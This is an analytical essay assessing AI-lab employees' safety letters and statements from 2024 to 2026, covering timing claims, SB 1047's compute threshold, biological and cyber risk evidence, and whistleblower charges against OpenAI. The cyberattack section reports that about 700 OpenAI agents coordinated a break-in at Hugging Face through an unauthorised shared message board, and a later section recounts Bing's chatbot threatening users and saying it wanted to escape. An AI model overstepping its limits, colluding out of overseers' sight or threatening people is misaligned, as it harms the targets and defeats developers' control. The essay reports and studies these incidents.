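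Anthropic's commercial interest is hard to determine. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, read the company's October filing to sell shares to the public and concluded that its core business plan was recursive self-improvement, and that it expected to lose to its rivals without that plan. A company with that plan has something to lose from a slowdown, which makes its support for one more credible. But Mowshowitz also concluded that Anthropic would pace development only as part of an industry-wide effort. Its support had therefore required little sacrifice so far.

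The economist Christian Catalini raised the hardest objection to answer when he asked why China would wait if American labs slowed down. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, thought an agreement could start with just the United States and China, but the timing was poor. The day before the statement came out, China's Commerce Ministry had accused the United States of "AI hegemonism" in a dispute over the copying of models. TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for 'Pacing The Frontier'* reports that when American AI executives called for a slowdown in September, China called it a "Cold War tactic". This makes an agreement less likely, but it doesn't make the signers' request unreasonable, because two governments that distrust each other need reliable ways to check compliance more than friendly ones do.

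### After the statement

OpenAI said that AI development might one day accelerate so much that "the world will need to pace" it, and that the company hoped to contribute to work led by the US government. Anthropic said it supported the petition, which it linked to its own research on recursive self-improvement. Meta declined to comment and Google did not immediately respond, according to ABC11's *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026). Axios reported that Altman had already discussed pacing tools with the White House and wanted the government, rather than any one company, to decide whether to use them.

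In September, Amodei went further than the statement by publishing an essay that urged companies to slow frontier development. White reported in *AI leaders support call to slow pace of frontier development* that other major developers backed him. Policymakers' reactions were mixed. Jacob Coxon, who had signed the July statement as an Anthropic employee, resigned in September and warned that AI companies were gambling with people's lives.

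The US government does not appear to have answered the statement directly. In August the White House finalised a voluntary framework for testing frontier models, but it had not published it by September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. An executive order in June had already set an August 1 deadline for the framework, so the statement did not prompt it.

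On September 29 the administration announced another executive order and an accord with AI companies. In *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*, Robles (2026) reported that the vice president praised the choice to work with the companies instead of regulating them. An accord between one government and AI companies falls short of the international effort the signers had asked for.

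## What the letters said about how soon dangerous systems could arrive

None of the four letters gives a year. The signers wrote "may soon" in September 2024 and "could be close" in July 2026, leaving readers to judge how soon they meant. Timing matters most for SB 1047, because a legislature has little reason to burden companies in 2024 over a danger that would not arrive until 2060.

| Letter | Wording on timing | What the signers committed themselves to | What would count against it |
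|---|---|---|---|
| Right to Warn letter | None | The risks are serious | No date could |
| August letter | "truly dangerous systems have not yet been built"; "We cannot wait for Congress to act" | No system of August 2024 was truly dangerous, but one might exist before Congress passed a law | A 2024 model capable of mass harm, or a strong federal law in good time |
| September statement | "may soon pose severe risks" | A real chance of severe risk within a short but unstated period | Years of stronger models that gave no real help with weapons or cyberattacks |
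| 2026 statement | Leading companies "believe they could be close to automating AI research" | The companies held this belief in July 2026 | Internal forecasts that put automation far away |

### What the phrases promise

*A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* mentions human extinction but gives no indication of when it might occur. This hardly matters for the letter's purpose, because an employee who sees managers suppress a test result needs protection whenever that happens.

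In *Letter from OpenAI Whistleblowers*, Saunders and Kokotajlo conceded that nobody had yet built a truly dangerous system. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection had taken a similar view in June 2024, when its analysis called it "Possible, but unlikely" that GPT-4 could cause a critical harm.

The other claim concerned whether Congress would act before dangerous AI systems arrived. The two men quoted Anthropic's worry that Congress would not act "in the necessary window of time", but they didn't say how long the window was. They were right about Congress, which had still passed no law comparable to SB 1047 by December 2026. It is harder to settle whether dangerous systems had arrived by then.

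The September statement, which Axios published, is vaguer. "May" allows for the danger never to appear, and "soon" has no end date, so no one can say exactly when the claim failed. Still, someone who expected severe risks only after 2040 could not honestly have signed it, and three years of stronger models that were useless to attackers would have made it look wrong.

*Pacing the Frontier* describes what the companies believe, and that statement could be true even if the companies were mistaken about their own research. The signers then make their own claim that there is "a real risk" that AI progress will outrun people's ability to understand or control it. Some of them made stronger claims in their personal comments. Shengjia Zhao of Meta wrote that the labs are "very close" to AI that can exceed the best people on almost every measure of intelligence. Micah Carroll of OpenAI expected that,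 at the current pace, new models would significantly raise the stakes of misuse and misalignment "every couple of weeks". Carroll's prediction is unusual because outsiders could start checking it within months.

### The dates that signers gave elsewhere

On the day the first letter came out, Kokotajlo put the chance of AGI by 2027 at 50 percent in a New York Times story that the NZ Herald republished. In an earlier job at an AI safety organisation, he had expected AGI around 2050, but he shortened his forecast after seeing how quickly AI was improving. He also put the chance that advanced AI would destroy or catastrophically harm humanity at 70 percent, but the story gave no date for that estimate.

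Two other signers gave looser forecasts that year. Saunders told the Senate in September that AGI could plausibly arrive in as little as three years. According to The Decoder, John Schulman thought before he left OpenAI that AGI would be possible in two to three years. Schulman signed only the 2026 statement. "Plausible" and "possible" are much weaker than an even chance, since someone who put the probability at 10 percent could use either word.

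A forecast of an even chance is hard to prove wrong. One common scoring method counts the outcome as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, then squares the difference between that number and the forecast, so lower scores are better. A forecast of 90 percent scores 0.01 if the event happens and 0.81 if it doesn't, while a forecast of 50 percent scores 0.25 either way. Kokotajlo will therefore deserve little credit or blame for that one forecast, whatever happens. If he meant the end of 2027, the forecast still had a year to run in December 2026.

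Kokotajlo moved his forecast later over the course of 2025. In April, his AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI agents become better than humans at "everything" around the end of 2027. His own median, the date by which he saw a 50% chance of such agents existing, was already mid-2028 by then, according to a copy of Wikipedia's article *Daniel Kokotajlo (researcher)*. By August it had moved to the end of 2029. In November, according to another copy of the article, he said his median for AGI was in the 2030s.

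Between June 2024 and November 2025, his median forecast moved at least two years later. That is more than the seventeen months that had passed, which suggests that his 2024 forecast was too early. But the revision was small compared with his previous change from 2050 to 2027, and he made it before the AI advances of 2026, so it may no longer be his view.

### Why a joint letter might leave dates out

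Kokotajlo's 50 percent estimate is weak evidence of what the other twelve Right to Warn signers expected. People who agree that a risk is serious often disagree widely about when it will arrive. To satisfy both someone who expected AGI in 2027 and someone who expected it in 2045, the letter would have had to give a date that was too late to worry anyone or too hedged to be informative. Agreeing on a date would have been even harder in 2026, with more than a thousand signers.

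Giving a date also invites debate about the date. Leopold Aschenbrenner discussed when AGI would arrive in his long essay *Situational Awareness*, published on the same day as the Right to Warn letter. By August 2, Kannegieter (2024) had set out obstacles to AGI by 2027 in *AI Timelines and National Security* and argued that Aschenbrenner's assumptions needed more scrutiny. That debate is reasonable, but it would have distracted the letter's readers from the case against confidentiality agreements, which doesn't depend on who is right about timing.

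If the letter had said 2027, critics could also have quoted Kokotajlo's later revisions against the whole group, including signers who had never shared his forecast. Confidentiality may be another reason the letter gave no date, since an employee's forecast can depend on unreleased models or plans for the next model.

These reasons are good enough for the Right to Warn letter but less satisfying for the September statement, because the bill would have imposed costs within a couple of years, while its benefits depended on when dangerous models appeared. The signers could have published their individual forecasts without agreeing on one, for example by reporting how many of them saw at least a 10 percent chance of severe risk by 2027. Newsom would then have known whether the signers meant one year or ten by "soon", and readers could later have checked how well lab employees predict their own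 field.

### A threshold ten times above the models of 2024

SB 1047 came closer to a date than any of the letters, because its threshold implied one. The Assembly committee's analysis put 10^26 operations at roughly ten times the computing power used to train any model that existed in June 2024. If the computing power behind the leading models grows fourfold every year, the time *t* in years until it has grown tenfold is the solution of 4^*t* = 10:

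*t* = ln 10 / ln 4 ≈ 2.303 / 1.386 ≈ 1.7 years

On that assumption, the leading models would have crossed the threshold around February 2026. That date isn't very sensitive to the growth rate. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reports that the record for computing capacity in a single data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024, or grown about 3.3-fold a year. If training compute had grown at that rate, the models would have crossed the threshold about three months later, in May 2026. But capacity is only a rough guide to training compute, since a company can train for longer or use several sites.

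Anthropic's figures show that the crossing date would have revealed little about danger. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer and a signer of the 2026 statement, published data on the company's models on December 4. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) responded to a proposal by OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki that labs agree on limits based partly on how well their models predict text. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that most of the Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, including some that set new performance records.

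The figure covers the later stages of training as well as the first, according to a forum post, *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026). A reply points out that, because the claim is only about "most" models, the largest ones, Mythos and Fable, could have used more. Anthropic may therefore have crossed the threshold roughly on schedule with one or two models, while most of its releases stayed outside SB 1047's initial definition of a covered model.

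Better methods explain much of the difference. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) combined many tests into a single scale of capability and estimated that the computing power needed to reach a given level falls about sixfold each year. At that rate, it would fall by a factor of 6^2.5, or about 88, over the two and a half years from June 2024 to December 2026. A developer could then match a June 2024 model trained with 10^26 operations using about 1.1 × 10^24, roughly 1 percent as many.

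If computing power grows fourfold a year and efficiency sixfold, the leading models gain the equivalent of 24 times as much computing power annually. A tenfold gain then takes ln 10 / ln 24, or about 0.7 years, so it would have arrived around March 2025 instead of February 2026. These dates are approximate because both growth rates are rough averages, but the calculation shows why a fixed number of operations doesn't reliably indicate how soon dangerous systems could arrive.

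The bill's $100 million cost condition would have become outdated in the same way. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank, estimated that the cost of training a model to a given level of capability falls about a thousandfold in five years. At that rate, matching a model that cost $100 million to train in June 2024 would cost about $3 million by December 2026.

The threshold also did not count the computing power a model uses after training, when it works on a task. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that letting agents use more of it changes how difficult a task they can solve. AISI's *More compute, more capability* cites the institute's March 2026 results suggesting that tests with modest limits on this computing power understate what models can do in cybersecurity. An attacker with a large budget might therefore be able to do more with a model than its developer's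 tests had shown.

The committee's staff had warned that the threshold could be wrong in either direction, since a model trained with 10^25 operations might one day be able to cause critical harm, and models trained with 10^26 might prove completely harmless. The final bill let a state agency change the threshold starting in 2027, which would have been too late for the models of 2026.

AI progress had already sped up when the letters of 2024 came out. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the best score on its capability index grew almost twice as fast in the two years after a turning point in April 2024 as in the two years before. Nobody could have been sure of this in mid-2024, with only two or three months of public data since the turning point. In hindsight, the speed-up makes the word "soon" look more reasonable than it may have looked to sceptics at the time.

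### Biological weapons

The September signers warned of cyberattacks on critical infrastructure and expanded access to biological weapons. Anthropic's view of the biological weapons risk changed within a year. In May 2025 the company released Claude Opus 4 under stricter safeguards because it could not rule out that the model would give people meaningful help with biological and similar weapons, according to its *System card* (2025), a public report on the model's abilities and risks. In the same year, a state working group found that evidence of weapons risk from novices had grown since March, in a passage that Senator Wiener's office quoted.

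"Could not rule out" is much weaker than evidence that a model helps. Models did well on written biology tests, but making a virus also takes practical skill. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested whether models help novices with practical laboratory work. They recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, and randomly assigned 76 to a group that could use the internet and 77 to a group that could also use leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests.

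Participants worked alone on five tasks that together modelled how someone might build a virus from a known genetic sequence. They worked in 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. The researchers gave them goals but no instructions. The main measure was whether a participant completed the three core tasks.

Four people in the AI group did so (5.2 percent), compared with five in the internet group (6.6 percent). The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks, including growing cells, where 68.8 percent succeeded, compared with 55.3 percent of the internet group. None of these differences was statistically significant. A later analysis that pooled all the tasks estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. Both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource.

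The trial is good evidence that AI did not turn amateurs into virologists in the summer of 2025, but much weaker evidence that AI gave no help, because so few people in either group finished. The AI group would have needed 13 successes against the other group's five for the difference to be statistically significant on the researchers' test, at the usual 5 percent cut-off. A 50 percent increase in successes would worry anyone responsible for public safety, yet the trial would almost certainly have missed it. The trial also did not test trained biologists working as a team, or models released since.

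Anthropic later rated some of those newer models against two thresholds, CB-1 for help with known chemical and biological weapons and the higher CB-2 for help with novel ones. In July 2026 it treated Claude Opus 5 as having reached CB-1 but not CB-2. Its card for *Claude Fable 5* and Claude Mythos 5, a less restricted version, also placed Mythos 5 below CB-2, but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". Anthropic thought Mythos 5 could significantly help well-resourced attackers if it had no safeguards.

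These ratings have a downside for Anthropic, even if a company that sells AI may like its products to sound powerful. The general version of its September model, Claude Fable 5.1, can't do certain biology and cybersecurity tasks that have both legitimate and harmful uses, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026).

The September statement's warning about biology had therefore partly come true within two years. By then, a company that builds the strongest models judged that they could help capable groups if the models were left unrestrained. But the statement's phrase "expanded access" suggests help for people who could not otherwise make a weapon, and the best experiment on novices found little such help from the models of 2025. None of this is evidence that anyone has made a biological weapon with an AI model's help.

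### Cyberattacks

The warning about cyberattacks has held up better. OpenAI rated GPT-6 Astra as its first model to reach the "critical" threshold for cybersecurity, according to a 2026 press release from Scott Wiener's office, *Lawmakers Behind State AI Safety Laws Call For Industry-Wide AI Safety Pact*. Under the 2025 version of OpenAI's safety framework, "critical" meant roughly that a model could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. When Dawn Song, a vice president at Meta, signed the 2026 statement, she wrote that her team's tests showed AI agents finding and exploiting flaws in real software, which, without proper safeguards, could enable large-scale attacks.

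By then OpenAI's agents had attacked a real company, Hugging Face. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), published on August 26, describes how the agents coordinated the hack over several days, using a shared message board that nobody had authorised. Two METR staff members and a contractor from Redwood Research, another AI safety group, carried out the investigation. About 700 agents took part, although OpenAI had meant to keep them isolated from one another, according to InfoQ's *Independent Investigation of Hugging Face Incident Reveals How Agents Collaborated and Behaved* (2026).

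The attack came less than two years after the September statement, which fits any ordinary meaning of "soon". It did not quite match the statement's warning about attacks on critical infrastructure, because Hugging Face is a platform where developers share AI models. The usual fear is also that a criminal or a hostile government will use a model as a weapon, but here the agents did something their own developer had not intended. The break-in is better evidence for the Right to Warn signers' fear of losing control of autonomous systems, though they did not say when that might happen.

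The "critical" rating and the break-in are different kinds of evidence. A rating describes what a model can do under test, but harm also depends on who uses the model, what safeguards it has and how well its targets defend themselves. A model that could disable a hundred power stations might never do so because its developer restricts access to it, while a much weaker model might do great damage to a hospital with unprotected systems.

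The agents' break-in at Hugging Face did harm, but far less than the mass casualties or $500 million in damage that SB 1047 counted as critical harm. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that, according to California officials, the break-in did not even meet the reporting threshold in SB 53. The September signers had predicted severe risks rather than disasters, so the lack of a disaster doesn't refute them. Someone could still argue that safeguards and ordinary computer security have been adequate so far.

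### Automated AI research

The claim in the 2026 statement is only a few months old, and the early evidence is mixed. The month Kaplan and Amodei signed the statement, Anthropic wrote in its system card for Claude Opus 5 that the model was "not close to substituting for our Research Scientists and Engineers". Anthropic also rated the model's research abilities on a par with those of Mythos 5, so it was not just describing a weaker model.

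The two documents can both be true, although they seem to contradict each other on a quick reading. The card described what one existing model could do, and the statement described what companies expected of future ones. A company might also automate most of the steps in its research long before it could do without researchers. Still, someone who read only the statement would probably have thought automation was nearer than someone who read only the card.

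*My picture of the present in AI*, a 2026 forum post, estimated that AI made engineering work at the labs about 1.6 times as fast but sped up overall AI progress by only 1.15 to 1.2 times. At 1.2 times the speed, a year's progress takes ten months. That would help a company in a race, but the estimate suggests the speedup was still short of the runaway acceleration the signers feared.

According to Radar Digital, METR estimates that OpenAI's pretraining loss has fallen four to ten times as fast since the start of 2026 as it did between 2022 and 2025. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text after its first stage of training. Tests of what the finished models can do have not shown a matching acceleration, and researchers disagree about why.

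Loss, which measures how well a model predicts text, may be a poor guide to ability. Radar Digital reports that three successive versions of Claude Sonnet had almost the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's own capability index. Later training made them more capable without improving their text prediction.

Better evidence on "could be close" would come from inside the companies. Anthropic has begun to publish some in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which covers the share of its AI research that AI does, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company divides its computing power. It also plans to let outside evaluators monitor these measures from inside the company. If AI's share of the research barely rose over the next few years, the belief the signers reported in July 2026 would look mistaken. In December, Kaplan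 still wrote of recursive self-improvement without human oversight as something that "we must avoid".

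## Which claims rested on undisclosed internal information

In August 2024 Saunders and Kokotajlo made five charges against OpenAI in *Letter from OpenAI Whistleblowers* and cited published sources for all of them. The footnotes cite newspaper stories, Altman's May 2023 Senate testimony and Leike's posts on X. Although both men had recently worked at the company, almost everything they told the governor was already public.

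The charges had already been published, but they were still not independent of the people repeating them. The two men cited a New York Times story for the charge about India, and the Times had gotten that allegation from Kokotajlo, one of the two.

OpenAI's response did little to help readers check the five charges. In Business Insider's *Former OpenAI researchers warn of 'catastrophic harm'* (2024), a spokesperson objected to "the mischaracterization of our position on SB 1047" and pointed to Kwon's letter about the bill. The article reports no reply to any of the charges.

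The table covers the main factual claims in all four letters. Some were already public, and some came from a signer's own experience. Others concern events inside OpenAI that outsiders learned about only because insiders talked. The rest are claims that companies have undisclosed knowledge or beliefs, made without giving the details.

| Kind | Claim | Source | Confirmation | What remains unknown |
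|---|---|---|---|---|
| Already public | Bing's chatbot threatened users | Users and journalists, by February 2023 | Microsoft acknowledged a tone it "did not intend" | How far OpenAI could have prevented it |
| Already public | Prominent safety researchers left OpenAI | Their own announcements | Undisputed | How many left because of safety |
| Own experience | OpenAI threatened the vested equity of departing staff | Kokotajlo and leaked contracts | Altman and Kwon admitted the provision existed | How many people it silenced |
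| Own experience | Companies can feasibly test for severe risks (September statement) | Lab employees | Companies already ran such tests | How many dangers the tests miss |
| Internal event | Microsoft tested GPT-4 in India without the required review | Kokotajlo, who had heard it from others | A former colleague's testimony in 2026, against Microsoft's denial in 2024 | Why the review did not come first |
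| Internal event | OpenAI suffered a major security breach | Two unnamed people | OpenAI confirmed an incident but disputed how critics described it | How much the stolen details were worth |
| Internal event | OpenAI fired a colleague partly for raising security concerns | The colleague, Leopold Aschenbrenner | None from OpenAI, which denied it | What the company's records of the dismissal show |
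| Undisclosed knowledge | OpenAI had "other internal security concerns" | Saunders and Kokotajlo | Partly, from Aschenbrenner's account | What the concerns were |
| Undisclosed knowledge | Companies hold substantial non-public information about risk | The 13 Right to Warn signers | Later disclosures, including the breach | Whether the anonymous signers knew of a specific danger |
| Undisclosed knowledge | Leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research | More than 1,000 employees, including chief scientists | OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the statement | How much unpublished evidence supports the belief |

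### GPT-4 in India

OpenAI and Microsoft had a joint Deployment Safety Board, which was supposed to review new models for major risks before release. Microsoft has written that the two companies agreed on capability levels that would trigger a review, established the board's processes in 2021, and used them for GPT-4. Kokotajlo alleges that Microsoft skipped a review it had helped to design.

He made the claim in a New York Times story of June 4, 2024, which the NZ Herald republished. He said that in 2022 Microsoft quietly began testing a new version of Bing in India, and that some OpenAI employees believed it contained GPT-4, which OpenAI had not yet released. He said he "was told" that Microsoft did not have the board's approval. The board learned of the test from reports that Bing was behaving strangely towards users, and then did nothing to stop a wider launch.

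Two months later, The Markup wrote that Kokotajlo had "witnessed" the violation, and that it involved a few thousand users. His account would be much stronger evidence if he had witnessed the violation than if he had heard about it from colleagues. The reporters chose both verbs, and both could be partly right if he saw the strange reports come in but learned from others that the approval was missing. It is safer to treat his account as second-hand.

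Microsoft denied this at the time. Its spokesperson Frank Shaw told the Times that the Indian tests had not used GPT-4 or any other OpenAI model. He said that Microsoft first released technology based on GPT-4 in early 2023, after "a predecessor to the safety board" had approved it. Another Microsoft spokesperson had said something similar in February 2023, before anyone had accused the company of skipping a review. *'You are irrelevant and doomed'* (Mollman, 2023) reported that she described the Indian chatbot as "based on earlier models" that Microsoft began testing there in late 2020. Kokotajlo's version could still be true, because a chatbot that started on older models in 2020 could have been running on GPT-4 two years later.

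Better evidence came in May 2026, during the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit accusing OpenAI of betraying its founding mission. TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope* reported the testimony of Rosie Campbell, who joined OpenAI's AGI readiness team in 2021 and left in 2024. She told the court that Microsoft had deployed a version of GPT-4 in India through Bing before the Deployment Safety Board evaluated it. Her testimony contradicts Shaw's denial about both the model and the review.

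Campbell's testimony is stronger evidence than an interview because she gave it in court, where OpenAI's lawyers could question her. It may not be fully independent of Kokotajlo's account, because the two could have heard the story from the same colleagues. But OpenAI's former board evidently took the episode seriously too, since TechCrunch described it as one of the red flags that led the board to dismiss Altman in November 2023. Windows Central relayed an earlier report that Altman had kept quiet about the test, though OpenAI's lead counsel disputed that report's allegations.

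The verdict was unlikely to settle the matter. According to ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates*, Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers told the lawyers, "This is not a trial on the safety risks of artificial intelligence." A dated approval from the safety board would settle the matter much faster.

On present evidence, the test probably did go ahead without the review, but the two men's description of it was hard on OpenAI. They wrote that the release was "in direct violation of OpenAI's internal safety procedures", which would lead most readers to assume that OpenAI had released the model. Microsoft released it, and the board belonged to both companies. If Kokotajlo's account is right, OpenAI's own failure was to let the wider launch go ahead after the board found out.

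The test was not especially dangerous either. Campbell testified that the model did not present a huge risk, and that the company needed to set "strong precedents" before the technology became more powerful. Kokotajlo told The Markup that SB 1047 would have prevented the violation or led an employee to report it promptly, but this is doubtful. GPT-4 was far below the bill's computing threshold, so it would not have been a covered model. An employee could also have reported an unreasonable risk of critical harm from a smaller model, but a search chatbot with a few thousand users is very unlikely to have qualified.

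### Bing's chatbot

The charge about Bing didn't require inside knowledge. In February 2023 the Times had published a front-page conversation in which the chatbot told the columnist Kevin Roose that its name was Sydney, that it wanted to escape the search engine and that it loved him. Three months earlier, according to Mollman's article in Fortune, a user in India named Deepa Gupta had complained on Microsoft's support forum that Sydney had called him "irrelevant and doomed". Fortune couldn't confirm that Gupta's transcript was genuine, but Microsoft confirmed that Sydney was a precursor of the new Bing.

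Microsoft responded by limiting the length of conversations and explained that very long ones could confuse the model. Its chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, said that such problems "would be impossible to discover in the lab". That may be so, but if Gupta's transcript was genuine, Microsoft could have discovered this one on its own forum in November.

Saunders and Kokotajlo wrote accurately that OpenAI "provided technology" to the chatbot, but they left out OpenAI's warning to Microsoft about the risks of launching a chatbot built on the unreleased GPT-4. The Wall Street Journal reported the warning in 2023, according to Business Standard's *Microsoft rushed Bing AI co-pilot despite warnings from OpenAI*. The warning suggests that OpenAI was more careful than the two men implied, but also that it had little control over what Microsoft did with its model.

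Shaw's defence of Microsoft makes the Bing episode look worse in one respect. If reviewers did approve the GPT-4 technology that Microsoft released in early 2023, a chatbot that later threatened people had passed its safety review. The complaint about India is that nobody carried out the review in time, which a company can fix by following its own rules. If a completed review missed the chatbot's behaviour, the company needs better tests.

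### The security breach

Early in 2023 a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging systems and took details of its technology from a forum where employees discussed their work, but did not reach the systems where the company builds and stores its models. The public learned of this more than a year later from a New York Times story, reprinted in The Star as *A hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that others could, too* (2024). The Times relied on two unnamed people familiar with the incident.

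They said that executives told staff about the hack at a meeting in April 2023 but decided not to announce it publicly because the hacker had taken no information about customers or partners. The executives believed the hacker was a private person who was not working for any foreign state, and they did not inform the FBI.

OpenAI later confirmed that an incident had happened. CryptoSlate quotes OpenAI spokesperson Liz Bourgeois as saying that the company had "addressed and shared" it with the board. She objected to how Aschenbrenner had described OpenAI's security, including this incident.

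Saunders and Kokotajlo contrast the breach with OpenAI's claim to have "strict internal security controls", which Altman made in his Senate testimony on May 16, 2023, only weeks after the staff meeting. The claim wasn't necessarily false, since a company with strict controls can still suffer a break-in. But anyone relying on it would have wanted to know about a recent theft, and the public had no way to find out.

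Of all the charges, this one best supports the general case for listening to employees. Saunders and Kokotajlo both worked at OpenAI in April 2023 and could have heard about the breach along with everyone else. The Right to Warn letter, which they signed in June 2024, a month before the Times story, doesn't mention it, and the August letter cites the Times rather than anyone's memory. If the two men did know, they didn't raise the breach publicly until the Times had reported it.

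They were much vaguer about "a series of other internal security concerns", and gave no dates, systems or consequences. These concerns could have ranged from a second theft to minor complaints about password policy.

### The firing of Leopold Aschenbrenner

Aschenbrenner was the colleague whom OpenAI had allegedly fired "in part for raising concerns about security practices." In June 2024, he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that he had written a memo in 2023 calling OpenAI's security "egregiously insufficient" to stop foreign actors from stealing model weights or key algorithmic secrets. He said that most of the colleagues and managers who read it called it helpful, and that the trouble began when he gave it to board members.

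He received his formal warning for that, and OpenAI dismissed him in spring 2024. A company lawyer asked him about his views on AGI, whether he and the Superalignment team were loyal to the company, and what he had been doing when the board dismissed Altman. He was one of the few employees who had not signed the letter demanding Altman's return. The company then went through his files and found a safety planning document he had sent to three outside researchers for comment. OpenAI called this a leak. He replied that colleagues shared ideas this way all the time, and that he had removed the one sensitive detail.

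In June, OpenAI did not answer Transformer's questions for *OpenAI employee says he was fired for raising security concerns to board*. In July, it denied firing him for that reason. Bourgeois told the Times, in a story reprinted by The Star, that the company appreciated the employee's concerns and that "this did not lead to his separation".

The two sides may disagree less than it seems. Aschenbrenner said OpenAI told him it was firing him, rather than just warning him, "because of the security memo", and explained that this meant the earlier warning he had received over the memo. On that account, the alleged leak started the disciplinary case and the earlier warning made the penalty heavier. OpenAI could then say that the leak caused his dismissal, while he could say that he would have kept his job if he had never written to the board. The letter's phrase "in part" describes his version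 fairly. If nobody at OpenAI told him this, the charge has almost no other support.

The letter adds no evidence of its own for this charge. Saunders had resigned in February, and Platformer dates the firing to April, the month Kokotajlo quit. The letter's footnote cites a Business Insider story about Aschenbrenner. The charge therefore depends on Aschenbrenner alone, who had an obvious grievance but was fairly generous to the company. He admitted he could have been more diplomatic, and said it would have been reasonable for OpenAI to part with him openly over their disagreements.

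The published accounts also conflict on dates. According to the Times, Aschenbrenner sent his memo to the board after the breach of early 2023. He told Patel that he wrote it a few weeks before "a major security incident" and took it to the board afterwards. But he joined OpenAI for the Superalignment team, which the company set up in July 2023, and Bourgeois said the board knew about the breach before Aschenbrenner arrived. So either he meant a later incident, or someone has the order of events wrong. If there was a second incident, it might be one of the "other" concerns in the letter, but Saunders and Kokotajlo did not say so.

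### The resignations

The departures were public, and the two men quoted Leike's posts about them, including his complaint about "shiny products" and his remark that OpenAI was "long overdue in getting incredibly serious about the implications of AGI". They also wrote that the departing safety researchers included co-founders, which was true of Sutskever and Schulman.

Kokotajlo had a more informative figure that he did not include in the letter. Fortune published it four days later, reporting that only about 16 of the roughly 30 people who had worked on AGI safety at OpenAI remained. That loss of nearly half is far more than ordinary turnover would explain, though the figure depends on who counts as working on AGI safety. He said the departures had not been coordinated and that people were "sort of individually giving up".

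The evidence on whether they gave up because OpenAI neglected safety comes from those who left. Aschenbrenner told Patel that OpenAI had recruited people by promising computing power for the Superalignment team, then decided not to keep the promise. Leike's complaint about struggling for computing power fits this account. In 2026 Campbell testified that people at OpenAI commonly talked about AGI and safety when she joined, and that OpenAI became "more like a product-focused organization" over time. She left after OpenAI disbanded her team.

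Some of Campbell's answers under questioning also helped OpenAI. She accepted that building AGI probably required a great deal of money, and said that in her "speculative opinion" OpenAI's approach to safety was better than that of Musk's company, xAI.

### What the Right to Warn signers said they knew

*A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* claimed that AI companies held non-public information about what their systems could do, whether their protective measures were adequate, and how great the risks of different harms were. A breach at OpenAI shows that the letter was right about protective measures. When the letter came out, hundreds of people at the company may have known that a hacker had been inside its messaging systems, but the public did not.

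The signatories were also right about capabilities, at least for unreleased models. Even OpenAI's board had trouble finding out what the company was doing. Tasha McCauley, who was on the board that dismissed Altman, testified in 2026 that the board was not confident it could trust the information it received, according to TechCrunch. She said Altman had not told the board about the decision to launch ChatGPT.

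The evidence on levels of risk is weaker. By July 2024 OpenAI, Anthropic and others had published studies finding that AI was not significantly more dangerous than a search engine, The Star reported. Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, said that the theft of its latest model would "probably not" be hugely harmful to society. Companies could have withheld more worrying results, but some of their private knowledge was presumably no more alarming than their published studies. Later, unnamed researchers alleged that OpenAI no longer tested rigorously for risks such as help with biological weapons, according to City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in 'reckless' AI push*. Outsiders would struggle to check this without the company's test records.

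Nearly any technology company has substantial non-public information, so the claim that AI labs have it is alarming only if some of that information is itself alarming. The signers' own statements are the best guide to whether any of it was.

Neel Nanda was the clearest on this point. In a statement that Zvi Mowshowitz reproduced, he wrote that his reason for signing was not that "I currently have anything I want to warn about" at his present or former employer, and that he had no specific criticism of their attitudes to whistleblowers. He signed because he expected AGI to be enormously consequential and thought that any lab trying to build it "must prove itself worthy of public trust".

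Nanda's statement is decent evidence that he knew of nothing alarming at Google DeepMind or Anthropic in June 2024. A confidentiality agreement could have stopped him from describing a problem, but it wouldn't have required him to say he knew of none, and he could have kept quiet. His statement doesn't cover colleagues whose work he never saw, or OpenAI.

Jacob Hilton wrote that the teams carrying out OpenAI's safety tests "may have little recourse if they find" that they lack the time to do the work properly, but he did not say that any team had found this. His one specific claim about OpenAI's internal documents was that the agreements people signed on joining had put their vested equity at risk if the company fired them for "cause", which included breaking confidentiality. He added that OpenAI had since withdrawn the clause and deserved credit for it.

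Kokotajlo disclosed specific internal information to the Times on the day of the letter. Besides the India test, he said that the safety procedures he saw rarely seemed to slow anything down. He also described a private conversation in 2023 in which he urged Altman to "pivot to safety". He said Altman claimed to agree, but little changed. This account is first-hand evidence of what Kokotajlo thought at the time, but weaker evidence about Altman, who may have meant what he said and then lost the argument to people who wanted faster releases.

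Saunders described an attitude rather than an event when he told the Times that he had not signed up to "put things out into the world and see what happens and fix them afterward". Many software companies work this way, and whether it is reckless depends on how dangerous the product is.

Of these four, only Kokotajlo described a particular safety failure inside a lab, and he had heard the most important part from others. Nobody outside the group can say what the six anonymous signers knew. Four of the six still worked at OpenAI, so they were in a better position than Saunders or Kokotajlo to know about its newest models.

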